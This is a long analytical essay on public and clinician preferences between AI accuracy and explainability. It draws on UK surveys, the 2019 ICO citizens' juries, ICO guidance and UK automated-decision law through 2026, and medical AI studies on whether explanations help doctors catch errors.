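| There should always be an explanation, even if all decisions are less accurate | 22% |
| Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them | 31% |

The institutes conclude that the public values explainability over accuracy, but the list of answers probably exaggerates this preference. Only one of the four statements favours accuracy, and it allows no exceptions. A person who wants accurate cancer scans but also wants reasons for a refused loan would have to choose the second statement, and so would someone who puts accuracy first in nearly every case. The statements also don't specify how much less accurate a system would be if it had to explain its decisions,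 so respondents could imagine a trivial loss.

The fourth statement, the most popular, combines explanation with a human decision-maker, so people who just don't want machines to make decisions would choose it too. Excluding those who chose it and those who gave no opinion, 17 percent put accuracy first, 45 percent sometimes wanted an explanation even if it reduced accuracy, and 38 percent always did. Support for explanations is still much higher than Nussberger and colleagues found with their slider.

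Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a second survey wave, which 3,513 UK adults answered in October and November 2024. This time 8 percent put accuracy first. The Institute reports that 62 percent thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, a figure that seems to include the 37 percent who wanted humans to decide. NatCen, which carried out the survey, gives the share who wanted humans to decide as 31 percent in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the same as in the first wave, so it is unclear whether that share has grown. A later poll of 1,928 UK adults, which Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* dates to late 2025, covered only the regulation of AI.

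The second wave also let respondents tick as many concerns as they liked about particular uses of AI. For loans, 54 percent worried that it would be hard to understand how decisions were reached, while 25 percent worried that the AI would be less accurate than banking professionals. For cancer scans, the figures were 41 and 23 percent. People who already expect a system to be accurate have little reason to tick inaccuracy as a concern, and in the same survey 46 percent expected AI to be more accurate than a doctor at predicting cancer risk. The gap therefore does not show that people value explanations about twice as much as accuracy.

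### Three systems with realistic accuracy

*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) reported an experiment that expressed the trade-off in numbers. Its 468 participants, mostly from the UK, imagined that they were deployers, meaning the people or organisations that use an AI system. Each had to choose one of three systems for a hospital diagnosing eye disease, an employer screening applicants, a lender scoring loans or a justice system selecting offenders for rehabilitation. System A was 75 percent accurate and fully transparent, system B 85 percent accurate and partly transparent, and system C 95 percent accurate and not transparent.

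The choices were numbered from 1 for system A to 3 for system C. The average was 1.99 and the standard deviation was 0.82, which implies that about a third of participants chose each system. So about a third accepted 25 errors in every hundred cases, rather than five, in exchange for full transparency, and another third made the opposite choice.

Hunsicker and colleagues also tested whether showing people error rates instead of accuracy rates changes which system they choose. Half of the participants saw the systems' accuracy rates, and the other half saw error rates of 25, 15 and 5 percent. The researchers expected the error rates to push people towards the most accurate system, but found no significant effect on their choices. Participants who saw error rates trusted their chosen system slightly less, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

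This makes the word "mistakes" a less likely explanation for the slider result but doesn't rule it out, because the estimated effect was in the expected direction and the experiment was too small to exclude a modest one. The ends of the slider look like the bigger problem, since the preference for accuracy disappeared once even the least accurate system was right three times in four. But Hunsicker and colleagues also added a compromise option, told participants that all three systems were already in use, and had them choose on behalf of an institution. Choosing for an institution may not matter much, because Nussberger and colleagues found no difference in an exploratory experiment that compared the viewpoints of a patient and of the person responsible for the decision.

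The type of decision did change people's choices. The researchers' statistical model implies that, among participants who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice, about 41 percent would choose the opaque, accurate system for medicine, compared with 27 percent for hiring or loans. Having to justify the choice also seemed to make people favour accuracy, but the researchers did not interpret this effect because it depended on which inattentive participants they excluded.

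Wording, accountability and the type of decision together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in people's choices. People inclined to trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, while those who enjoyed exploring technology tended to choose transparency. However, the researchers asked about these attitudes after people had chosen a system, so the choice may have influenced their answers.

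### Which findings hold up

The ranking of accuracy and explanation changed from one question to another. The slider showed a modest preference for accuracy, the British statements showed a strong preference for explanation, and the three systems produced a tie. Wording may not be the only cause, because the samples also differed. In the main trade-off studies, the people who used the slider were all American and most came from online panels of volunteers, whereas the second British wave used a randomly recruited panel. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to ask random halves of the same sample different versions of the question, as Hunsicker and colleagues did with error rates.

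The finding that people consider explanations important is much more robust than the ranking. It holds in the United States, Britain and Denmark, whether researchers write "explainable" or "understandable", and at every level of accuracy that Nussberger and colleagues tested. But it can't justify a rule that makes a system less accurate in order to provide explanations.

The type of decision also affects answers under several wordings, but not always in the same direction. Danes rated explanations as more important for a medical diagnosis than for a loan, yet Hunsicker's participants were more willing to give up transparency in medicine than in lending. Nussberger and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised the stakes. Ratings alone would therefore make explanations seem most important in the cases where people are most willing to give them up.

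In the British survey, older people were more likely than younger ones to want humans to make the decisions. In the Danish survey, older people tended to rate the safeguards as more important.

Support for a human role is strong in the surveys that asked about it. The most popular British statement included a human role, and people in Denmark rated human responsibility highest of the five safeguards for medical diagnosis. But neither the slider nor the choice between three systems included a person who could overrule the AI, and the British statement offered human decisions in place of AI ones. None of these surveys asked how many extra errors people would accept in return for human oversight.

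## Two citizens' juries on stroke, kidneys, recruitment and crime

Unlike the survey respondents, the 36 members of the two British citizens' juries had five days to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. One jury met in Coventry from 18 to 22 February 2019 and the other in Manchester the following week, according to *Citizens Juries Artificial Intelligence*, an account by the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that helped run them. Nearly all the jurors chose accuracy over explanation in medicine, but most wanted at least a partial explanation in recruitment and criminal justice.

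The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, commissioned the juries together with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester. The ICO was about to write guidance on explaining AI decisions and wanted to know what the public expected.

### What the jurors heard

According to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn* (2019), the jurors heard from four experts on the first two days. Sonia Olhede described the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and Rhiannon Webster described the law. Andre Freitas then argued for prioritising accuracy, and Alan Winfield for prioritising explanations.

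On the next two days, the jurors considered four imaginary cases. The National Health Service (NHS) wanted to diagnose strokes and to match donated kidneys with patients, a company wanted to shortlist job applicants, and a police force wanted to choose which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting them. For each case, jurors watched an interview with an expert in the field, and a fifth expert, Allan Tucker, told them what kind of explanation to expect. They discussed the options in small groups and then voted anonymously.

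The same three systems were on offer each time:

- An expert system, which follows rules written by people, was 75 percent accurate. Anyone could trace its reasoning from start to end.
- A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was 85 percent accurate, about as good as a human expert. People could find out which factors mattered but not how they mattered.
- A deep learning system was 95 percent accurate and gave no explanation.

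Hunsicker and colleagues later used the same three combinations in their online experiment.

Before the organisers selected them, 23 of the 36 jurors (64 percent, the same share as in a national survey) said they were uncomfortable with leaving more decisions entirely to machines as the machines became more accurate. Early in the week, jurors worried about lost jobs, hacking and robots taking over, according to HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a summary of the Manchester research project.

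### How they voted

| | Stroke | Kidneys | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose 75% accuracy, full explanation | 0 (0%) | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
| Chose 85% accuracy, partial explanation | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| Chose 95% accuracy, no explanation | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |
| Called an explanation very or fairly important | 10 (28%) | 13 (36%) | 24 (67%) | 26 (72%) |

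If we weight each system's error rate by the votes it received, the average juror accepted about 6 errors in every 100 kidney matches but 17 in every 100 criminal justice decisions. In both cases, the most accurate system would have made only 5 per 100.

The kidney votes also show how far ratings can differ from choices. Thirteen jurors called an explanation at least fairly important, but only three chose a system that would give one. At least ten therefore valued explanations but gave them up for accuracy. The earlier surveys could not show this because the same person rarely answered both questions.

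The two juries largely agreed except on recruitment, where Manchester's jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the 85 percent system. Both juries had the same materials, experts and facilitators, so the difference must have come from the jurors themselves and what they said to each other. If the ICO had paid for only one jury, it would have found either strong support for a compromise or no preference, depending on the city. The combined figure of 56 percent is therefore a poor guide to public opinion on recruitment. The medical result is more reliable because it appeared in both cities.

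On the last day, the jurors answered general questions. None wanted an explanation in every context, and only one wanted AI to explain decisions that a human would not normally explain. Where humans usually give reasons, most jurors wanted AI explanations to be similar to human ones.

### Why medicine was different

In the stroke case, jurors thought mainly about saving lives. They wanted a fast, correct diagnosis and thought explanations could come later. In the kidney case, van der Veer and colleagues report that jurors hoped better matching would mean fewer rejected organs and therefore less waste. A group in Coventry compared a matched patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order in which the balls were drawn.

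This comparison is less convincing for people who don't get a kidney. Tom, 57th in the imaginary queue described by Babic and colleagues, won nothing and may well want to know whether the draw was fair. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute concede that their questions may have led jurors to think about the majority who receive a correct decision instead of the minority who receive a wrong one. With kidneys, even a correct match leaves other patients waiting. But one juror said that the data would favour people who were already relatively healthy, so the system could widen existing inequalities.

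In recruitment, jurors put little weight on accuracy because they did not think there was necessarily one "best person for the job". Their doubt is a good reason to be suspicious of the 95 percent figure. An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, whereas later tests can show whether a patient had a stroke. Jurors also wanted applicants to know which requirement they had failed, so that they could improve. Some worried that past hiring data would carry old biases into new decisions, while others thought that AI might correct the biases of human recruiters.

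The jurors may have been more interested in feedback because many had probably applied for jobs recently and could easily imagine an unexplained rejection. The organisers recruited 32 of the 36 through a job website and paid each juror £500.

The criminal justice case produced the most passionate debate. Jurors wanted proof that the system was not biased, and several doubted that software could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. Jurors thought an explanation could start a conversation between the offender and the police and give the offender specific things to work on. Those who preferred the most accurate system argued it would protect the public better or remove the biases of individual officers.

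Some of these arguments are really about human oversight. One group in Manchester liked the fully explained system because offenders would have more contact with officers, who would take their remorse into account. But readable rules don't provide that contact, which requires an officer who listens and can change the decision. Jurors could not vote for a human decision-maker or a power to overrule the system, so some may have chosen the expert system because it seemed closest to having a person decide. In separate juries described in the RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, participants discussing police stop-and-search decisions asked for a "human in the loop".

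Jurors also wanted people to stay involved in medicine. They were willing to give up an explanation of a kidney match, but they still expected a doctor to tell the patient about the match and answer questions. They asked who would be responsible if an automated decision was wrong.

### Could the witnesses have caused the difference?

In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association, who could both describe what a decision means for patients. In the other cases, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the votes.

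The choice of witnesses could have moved jurors towards accuracy or towards explanations. Hearing from a patient on the waiting list probably raised support for the most accurate system, because it made the harm of a failed match vivid. A doctor might instead have talked about having to answer for a diagnosis she could not explain, which might have lowered support for the accurate but opaque system. But a rejected job applicant would probably have made jurors want explanations in recruitment even more. If jurors had heard from the patients' side in the medical cases and from applicants and offenders in the others, the gap between the medical and non-medical cases might have been wider.

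The medical evidence may have influenced jurors. One of them justified a vote on stroke by citing evidence that most patients don't ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. That evidence may have come from the support worker, and a stroke specialist might not have thought to mention it.

Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment provides a rough check on the witnesses' influence, because its participants heard none. They too were more willing to choose the opaque system in medicine than in hiring, but only by an estimated 14 percentage points, a far smaller difference than in the juries. So the witnesses probably did not create the difference, but they may have enlarged it. The juries' five days of discussion may have done so too, as may the choice of cases, since the experiment used an eye disease, which is less urgent than a stroke.

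### When an explanation pays for itself

One argument for choosing a less accurate system is that people can use its explanations to find mistakes and appeal. We can calculate how well appeals would have to work. Suppose that they correct a share *c* of the explainable system's errors and none of the opaque system's errors. The explainable system is then left with this error rate:

(1 − c) × (1 − explainable accuracy)

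It matches the opaque system when this equals 1 − opaque accuracy, which gives:

c = 1 − (1 − opaque accuracy) ÷ (1 − explainable accuracy)

If the opaque system is 95 percent accurate and the explainable one is 85 percent accurate, c = 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or two thirds. In every 100 decisions, the opaque system makes five errors and the explainable one makes 15, so appeals have to correct ten of the 15 for the explainable system to match the opaque one. The fully explained system is 75 percent accurate, so appeals have to correct 20 of its 25 errors, or four fifths. If someone could build an explainable system with 94 percent accuracy, appeals would have to correct only one error in six.

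Two thirds is a high target for an appeals process, because only people who lose out have a reason to appeal. An applicant who was wrongly shortlisted won't complain. If half of the system's errors favour the people it judges, their appeals can correct at most the other half.

Appeals also have to succeed in time to help. Stroke patients need treatment quickly, so correcting a diagnosis the next week may not help them. Jurors thought kidney matching was less urgent, but surgeons cannot give a kidney to somebody else after transplanting it. An employer can add an applicant to the shortlist before the interviews, and the police can reconsider before they prosecute. These differences fit the pattern of the votes, although the jurors did not estimate how many errors appeals would correct.

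The formula leaves out several other factors, some of which raise the threshold. Appeals sometimes overturn correct decisions. If they did so in 2 percent of the 85 correct cases, they would create 1.7 new errors, and the share of original errors they had to correct would rise from 67 to 78 percent. People can also appeal against an opaque decision, for example by asking an official to review the case. If such appeals corrected a quarter of the opaque system's errors, appeals against the explainable system's decisions would have to correct three quarters of its errors.

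The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute admit that they may have overemphasised the accuracy of some systems and left out information about robustness, or how well a system performs in unfamiliar conditions. If the opaque system's accuracy fell to 90 percent in real use while the explainable system's stayed at 85 percent, appeals would need to correct only a third of its errors to close the gap. A single successful appeal can also reveal a fault that affects thousands of people.

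The calculation treats all errors as equally bad and values explanations only for helping to correct them. But the jurors pointed out that an applicant whom the company was right to reject can still learn from the reasons. The calculation also leaves out the burden of appealing and how much better some people are at it than others.

### What the regulator took from the juries

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a legal right to an explanation of every AI decision may go against people's preferences and interests, and they recommend different rules for different fields. The ICO funded part of the research and its employee Carl Wiper co-wrote the paper, so the findings had a direct route into policy, regardless of how much authority such panels should have over rules.

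In March 2019, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, discussed the results with 57 data scientists, executives, lawyers and others who worked with AI, 43 of them from the private sector. The participants generally considered the jurors' demands modest and achievable. Some executives said organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions when the real obstacle was cost. If these executives were right, the jurors may have given up explanations they could have had without losing much accuracy.

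The two bodies published their guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year*). It covers organisations that use AI to make decisions about people or to help staff make them. The juries' influence is clearest in the chapter *What are the contextual factors?*, where the ICO lists five things that affect what people want to know: the field, the impact of the decision, the data behind it, its urgency and the audience. The ICO attributes this list to research "particularly with members of the public".

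The guidance recommends different explanations for different situations. For an urgent medical decision, an organisation should focus on explaining what the result means for the patient and how it has tested the system's safety and performance. If a decision uses data about people's behaviour or circumstances, the organisation should explain where the data came from and what it has done to prevent discrimination. It should also explain the reasoning behind the decision, so that people can change what they do next time.

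This only partly follows the jurors' votes. In the stroke case, 31 of them chose a system that would give no explanation, but the ICO advises organisations to explain the basic reasoning even for minor decisions such as product recommendations. The ICO interpreted the medical votes to mean that jurors wanted a different sort of explanation. This is supported by comments from some jurors, who expected doctors to provide other explanations later. However, nobody asked the jurors what an explanation should contain, so the votes alone don't show that they wanted safety information instead of reasons.

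Evidence that a hospital has tested its system is also closer to what Babic and colleagues call a justification. A hospital could provide such evidence for the most accurate system the jurors voted on, so this part of the guidance doesn't require anyone to give up accuracy.

### The guidance in 2026

The guidance has never been binding. ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code. It remains online, but a notice on ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* says it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO still relies on it. Rijo's (2026) *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* reports that in October 2026 the regulator included it among four pieces of existing guidance on which it is building its approach to AI agents.

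Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that UK law used to prohibit organisations from making significant decisions entirely by machine, with narrow exceptions, but since 5 February 2026 has generally allowed it if they provide safeguards. People can still demand a meaningful human review and challenge the result. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the rules remain stricter for especially sensitive data, including health records. The law is therefore more cautious about automating medicine, where the jurors were most willing to give up explanations, than about automating ordinary job shortlisting. However, the jurors did not vote on whether a machine may decide alone, which is what these rules cover.

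Between March and May 2026, the ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO warns organisations in the draft not to confuse people with overly technical accounts of algorithms or code. The jurors were similarly concerned about explanations that patients and offenders would not understand.

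Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The code will probably take effect in 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO will have to take the code into account when enforcing the law, and so will courts in relevant cases. Neither has to do this with the 2020 guidance.

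MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights are pressing for firmer protection. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which they published in September, says the opacity of AI systems creates serious risks to human rights and calls the existing law patchy and confused. The jurors would probably have agreed about profiling offenders, but most accepted the same opacity in a stroke ward. The code's drafters will have to decide whether to keep that distinction.

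## Medical diagnosis: what patients, doctors and ethicists ask for

In the stroke case, 31 of the 36 British jurors chose the most accurate system even though it would explain nothing. Danes in a conjoint experiment on health care seem to value explanation more than accuracy. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) found that explanation influenced participants' choices about four times as much as accuracy did. Whether a doctor was responsible for the decision mattered more than explanation and accuracy together.

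### How 1,027 Danes chose

The researchers held two focus groups in September 2019 to find out what people cared about in a medical AI, and chose six features. In the main survey, 1,027 adults from a panel designed to resemble the Danish population each made 12 choices. Each time, they saw three AI systems that a hospital might use to diagnose or treat them, and picked the best one or "None of these".

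The researchers used these choices to calculate a score for each version of each feature. A higher score means that people chose systems with that version more often, other things being equal.

| Feature | Versions and their scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | Doctor 1.90; AI system −1.90 | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As good as a doctor's 1.11; less than a doctor's −0.27; none −0.84 | 27.3% |
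| Discrimination | Tested for bias 0.60; not tested −0.60 | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a doctor 0.27; somewhat better 0.05; equally good −0.32 | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Diagnosis 0.12; treatment planning −0.12 | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Less severe only 0.06; all diseases −0.06 | 1.5% |

A feature's weight depends on the gap between the scores of its best and worst versions, which is about 1.9 points for explanation and 0.6 for performance. The weights therefore depend partly on which versions the researchers offered, and even the worst-performing AI they offered was as good as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues left out worse ones because they did not expect hospitals to use them, but they concede that including them would probably have given performance more weight. Performance would have weighed as much as explanation if people had scored a worse AI 1.4 points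 below one that matched a doctor, and as much as responsibility if they had scored it 3.2 points below.

However, the missing versions don't fully explain the difference from the juries. Adding up the scores for whole systems gives −0.57 for an AI that is significantly better than a doctor but gives no explanation, and −0.59 for one that only matches a doctor and explains less than a doctor would. The jurors faced a similar choice between the 95 percent system and the partly explained 85 percent system, which was about as accurate as a human expert. The Danish scores imply a nearly even split, but the jurors voted 31 to 5 for the more accurate system.

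One likely reason is that the jurors knew the better system would make ten fewer errors in every hundred diagnoses, whereas "significantly better" doesn't specify an amount. The jurors were also thinking about a stroke, while the Danes were thinking about hospital care in general.

The experiment contradicts the claim that patients put accuracy first. An AI that matched a doctor in both accuracy and explanation would score 0.79, far above the more accurate AI without explanations. But the result is compatible with a narrower claim, that patients insist on an AI at least as accurate as a doctor and then care more about other things than about further gains in accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't offer participants an AI less accurate than a doctor.

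The feature with the most weight, a doctor being responsible, is also the hardest to interpret. People who wanted this may have wanted human oversight, with somebody checking the AI's work, or they may only have wanted somebody to blame. The Danish ratings of safeguards have the same ambiguity.

Chronic illness and recent hospital stays made no significant difference to any of the weights, so the results don't just reflect the views of healthy people. Performance mattered somewhat more to younger and better-educated respondents, but not enough to change the overall order.

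### Patients in 43 countries and the Australian public

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a much larger survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 2023. Of those who answered the question, 70.2 percent preferred an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a decision path they could understand over one with "higher accuracy" whose decision path they could not. The share ranged from 62.8 percent in Asia to 80.8 percent in South America.

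This wording makes it easy to choose the explanation, because both systems are highly accurate and the patient doesn't know how many more errors the system with the explanation would make. The patients also differed about which errors they most wanted to avoid. 46.5 percent favored an AI that misses almost no diagnoses but often raises false alarms, while 36.3 percent favored one that rarely raises false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis. A patient could reasonably choose the less accurate of two systems if most of its errors were false alarms that another test would correct.

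The patients were clearer about who should decide. Most (72.9 percent) wanted doctors and AI to make the diagnosis together, with the doctor having the final say, and 6.6 percent wanted doctors to work alone. Only 6.9 percent would let the AI decide alone or have the final say. Hospital staff handed out the questionnaires, and the patients were not a random sample, so people who distrust doctors may be underrepresented.

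Australians also wanted both accuracy and human contact. In *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services in Australia* (2022), Isbanner, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked 4,448 adults in March 2020 to imagine a machine that reads a medical test, makes the diagnosis and recommends treatment. Respondents rated the importance of several features from 1 ("extremely important") to 5 ("not at all important"). Accuracy ranked first with a mean of 1.49, followed by human contact and knowing who was responsible (both 1.78), then explanation (1.86).

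The researchers then asked 2,000 of these people whether, in health and social services, they valued more speed, convenience and accuracy or more human contact and discretion. After weighting, 52 percent leaned towards human contact and discretion, 20.3 percent leaned towards speed, convenience and accuracy, and 27.7 percent chose the middle. The article's summary says that four in five valued human contact and discretion more, but this is true only if we count everyone in the middle as preferring them.

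Accuracy came first in the ratings, but in this choice fewer people picked the option that included it. That may be because the option also included speed, which people had rated much lower. Someone might accept a slower answer in order to speak to a nurse, but not a less accurate one. A separate question shows more directly that people want doctors to understand the systems they use. Only 29.1 percent supported hospital AI whose recommendations doctors could not explain, and 41.6 percent opposed it. More people, 48.3 percent, opposed AI that would cause doctors to lose their skills.

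### What doctors want to know

Doctors appear to want explanations even more than patients do. Diprose and colleagues surveyed 170 physicians, and 88 percent preferred explainable AI. But van der Veer and colleagues point out that the physicians did not have to give up any accuracy for it, so the figure doesn't show that physicians disagree with the jurors.

Interviews suggest that patients and clinicians have similar priorities. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) analyses interviews with 14 physicians, six nurse coordinators and 18 patients at six American medical centres. The interviews were about a planned calculator that would predict how long a patient with advanced heart failure would survive with an implanted heart pump. Seventeen of the patients already had the pump.

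Physicians and patients both talked mainly about how accurate the predictions would be. Some physicians would accept about 70 percent accuracy, while others wanted 90 percent or more. Both groups wanted researchers to test the calculator on new patients. They also wanted to know whether its data came from people like the patient being assessed. One physician noted that the available records covered only patients whom doctors had selected for a pump, so they could not show what happens to people who go without one.

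Neither group worried much about black boxes. One physician said, "If it works well then it works well." But explanations mattered more when the calculator disagreed with the doctor. The same physician said it would be hard to go against clinical instinct without seeing which variables had raised the patient's risk. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues distinguish between explaining where a model's data come from and explaining how the model processes them. Their interviewees mostly wanted the first, which a hospital can provide even when nobody can follow the model's calculations.

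This study was small and its interviewees had not yet used the calculator, but other interviews support its findings. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 10 of 11 health professionals and 14 of 20 patients said they would need evidence that the system was valid before trusting it. Eight of the patients would trust it if their doctor did. Patients who rely on their doctor this way may not need an explanation themselves, but they need the doctor to have good reasons to trust the system.

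### Aspirin and the "lethal prejudice"

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that those grounds need not include an explanation. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They use both because the drugs work. He thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why. If a simpler model is less accurate, choosing it puts patients at risk. He calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no evidence that some other benefit makes up for that risk.

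Many writers on medical ethics disagree. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, for example, concludes that leaving explanations out of clinical systems threatens core ethical values in medicine. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) accept in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that the drug examples count against banning opaque systems, but think doctors can still have good reasons to prefer a system they understand.

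Their main point is that a correct prediction helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. Doctors sometimes ignore good advice from algorithms, especially when they cannot see how the algorithm works. Suppose doctors working alone get 80 of 100 diagnoses right, an interpretable system gets 90 right and a black box gets 95. If doctors always follow the interpretable system, they will get 90 right. If they follow the black box in a share *u* of cases and otherwise rely on their own judgement, they will get:

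correct diagnoses = 80 + 15*u*

The black box is therefore better only if doctors follow it more than two thirds of the time. This assumes they are as likely to ignore its good advice as its bad advice.

Hatherley and colleagues add that even if doctors' preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, developers have reason to build them, because doctors may not use other kinds. This is sensible advice for a company, but a weak reason for a permanent rule requiring interpretability. If doctors reject a system that would save lives, a hospital could train them to use it better instead of giving patients a less accurate one. The physicians Kostick-Quenet and colleagues interviewed might readily accept such a system if they saw good test results.

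London's comparison with drugs has a weakness too. Doctors trust aspirin because patients who take it feel better. Developers of diagnostic AI often show only that their system gives the right answers for past cases, and Hatherley and colleagues stress that better answers don't always lead to better health. A drug also has the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas a model trained in one hospital may do worse with another's patients or scanners. The comparison therefore supports using black boxes that researchers have tested on patients, as they would a drug, much more than it supports using those with only a high accuracy figure.

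Some AI systems now have better evidence. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, some radiologists read mammograms in the usual way, and others used an AI that rated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists using the AI found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent less reading, without significantly more false alarms. In 2026, the researchers reported that cancers discovered between screenings were no more common in the AI group. Radiologists could see which areas the AI had marked, but not why it had given a woman her score. So patients can benefit from a system that doctors only partly understand, as London argued, although radiologists still made the final decision.

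Some tools that doctors use without fully understanding are still more transparent than a black-box AI system. Mayo Clinic Platform's *We Need to Open Up the AI Black Box* gives the example of a common score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. Few clinicians know the research behind it, but they can add up the points and see which of a patient's conditions raised the total.

### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

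The calculation above treats doctors as if they followed or ignored advice at random. Explanations would be far more valuable if they helped doctors reject bad advice and follow good advice. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 health professionals were concerned that AI could be wrong while sounding confident. One surgeon feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question it.

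*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed some patients without AI and others with an AI's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions, for example by making the AI diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the AI.

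Working alone, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The normal AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps therefore recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased AI, and even this could have been chance, since the uncertainty range includes both a small harm and a benefit of 7 points. The improvement was this small even though the heat maps often highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, which should have made the AI's errors unusually easy to spot.

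This weakens the case for laws or guidelines that rely on explanations to protect patients from faulty AI. It does less to weaken the argument of Hatherley and colleagues, who had already rejected post hoc explanations of this kind. They argued that highlighting part of a scan gives a doctor little reason to accept a conclusion, particularly if the doctor disagrees with it. Their argument is for models that doctors can follow directly.

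In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested something closer to that. Their model estimates the age of a fetus by comparing an ultrasound scan with example images, and users can see which examples it relied on. Ten sonographers were wrong by 23.5 days on average when they worked alone and by 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. Seeing the examples as well reduced the error to 14.3 days, but the further reduction was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them. With only ten participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit from the examples, but most of the improvement clearly came from the estimate.

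Explanations may do more to help doctors accept correct advice than to help them reject wrong advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that doctors who don't specialize in reading X-rays benefit from explained AI advice when it is correct. It also notes that people in earlier studies often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice. For example, a junior doctor may benefit from seeing where a fracture is, but be no better at noticing that the AI has marked a harmless shadow.

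Understanding a model may be more useful to people who have time to investigate it. Researchers ran many invented patients through Britain's liver score and worked out why it disadvantaged cancer patients. No doctor could do this during a consultation. A hospital might therefore have good reason to demand a model that its safety team can examine, even if explanations of individual diagnoses rarely help doctors catch errors.

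### What doctors gain from having the last word

If explanations seldom help doctors catch errors, it is unclear who benefits from requiring them, and from requiring that a doctor make the final decision. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that doctors may care more about explanations than patients do because doctors often have to answer for their decisions, and because an AI that gives no reasons changes their position as decision-makers. The concern about accountability could reflect a duty to patients or a fear of being sued, and the concern about their position could be about protecting patients or professional status.

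Fear of liability accounts for doctors' demand for explanations better than for their demand to have the final say. If a doctor follows bad advice from an AI, an explanation that looked reasonable at the time may help in court. But having the final say makes the doctor easier to sue, because a doctor who had no power to overrule the AI could blame the hospital or the manufacturer. Doctors who cared only about avoiding lawsuits might therefore be glad to give it up. Clinicians interviewed for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, a study in Northern Ireland, knew that the burden of the final decision would fall on them.

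Income and status better explain why doctors want the last word. A rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis guarantees work for doctors, however good the AI becomes. The reduced reading workload in MASAI would help an overworked radiologist on a salary, but it could cut the income of one paid per scan. The rule also preserves the authority of specialists whose skill lies in making the judgements that AI now makes.

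Yet a conscientious doctor would have good reasons to support the same rule. The patient may mention a symptom that never reached the database, or may prefer living with a small risk to having an operation. Somebody has to discuss the diagnosis with her and notice when the recommended treatment makes no sense for her. Patients also support the rule, and they earn nothing from it, so professional self-interest can't fully explain its popularity. But patients may overestimate how often doctors catch an AI's errors, and their support doesn't show that the rule makes them healthier.

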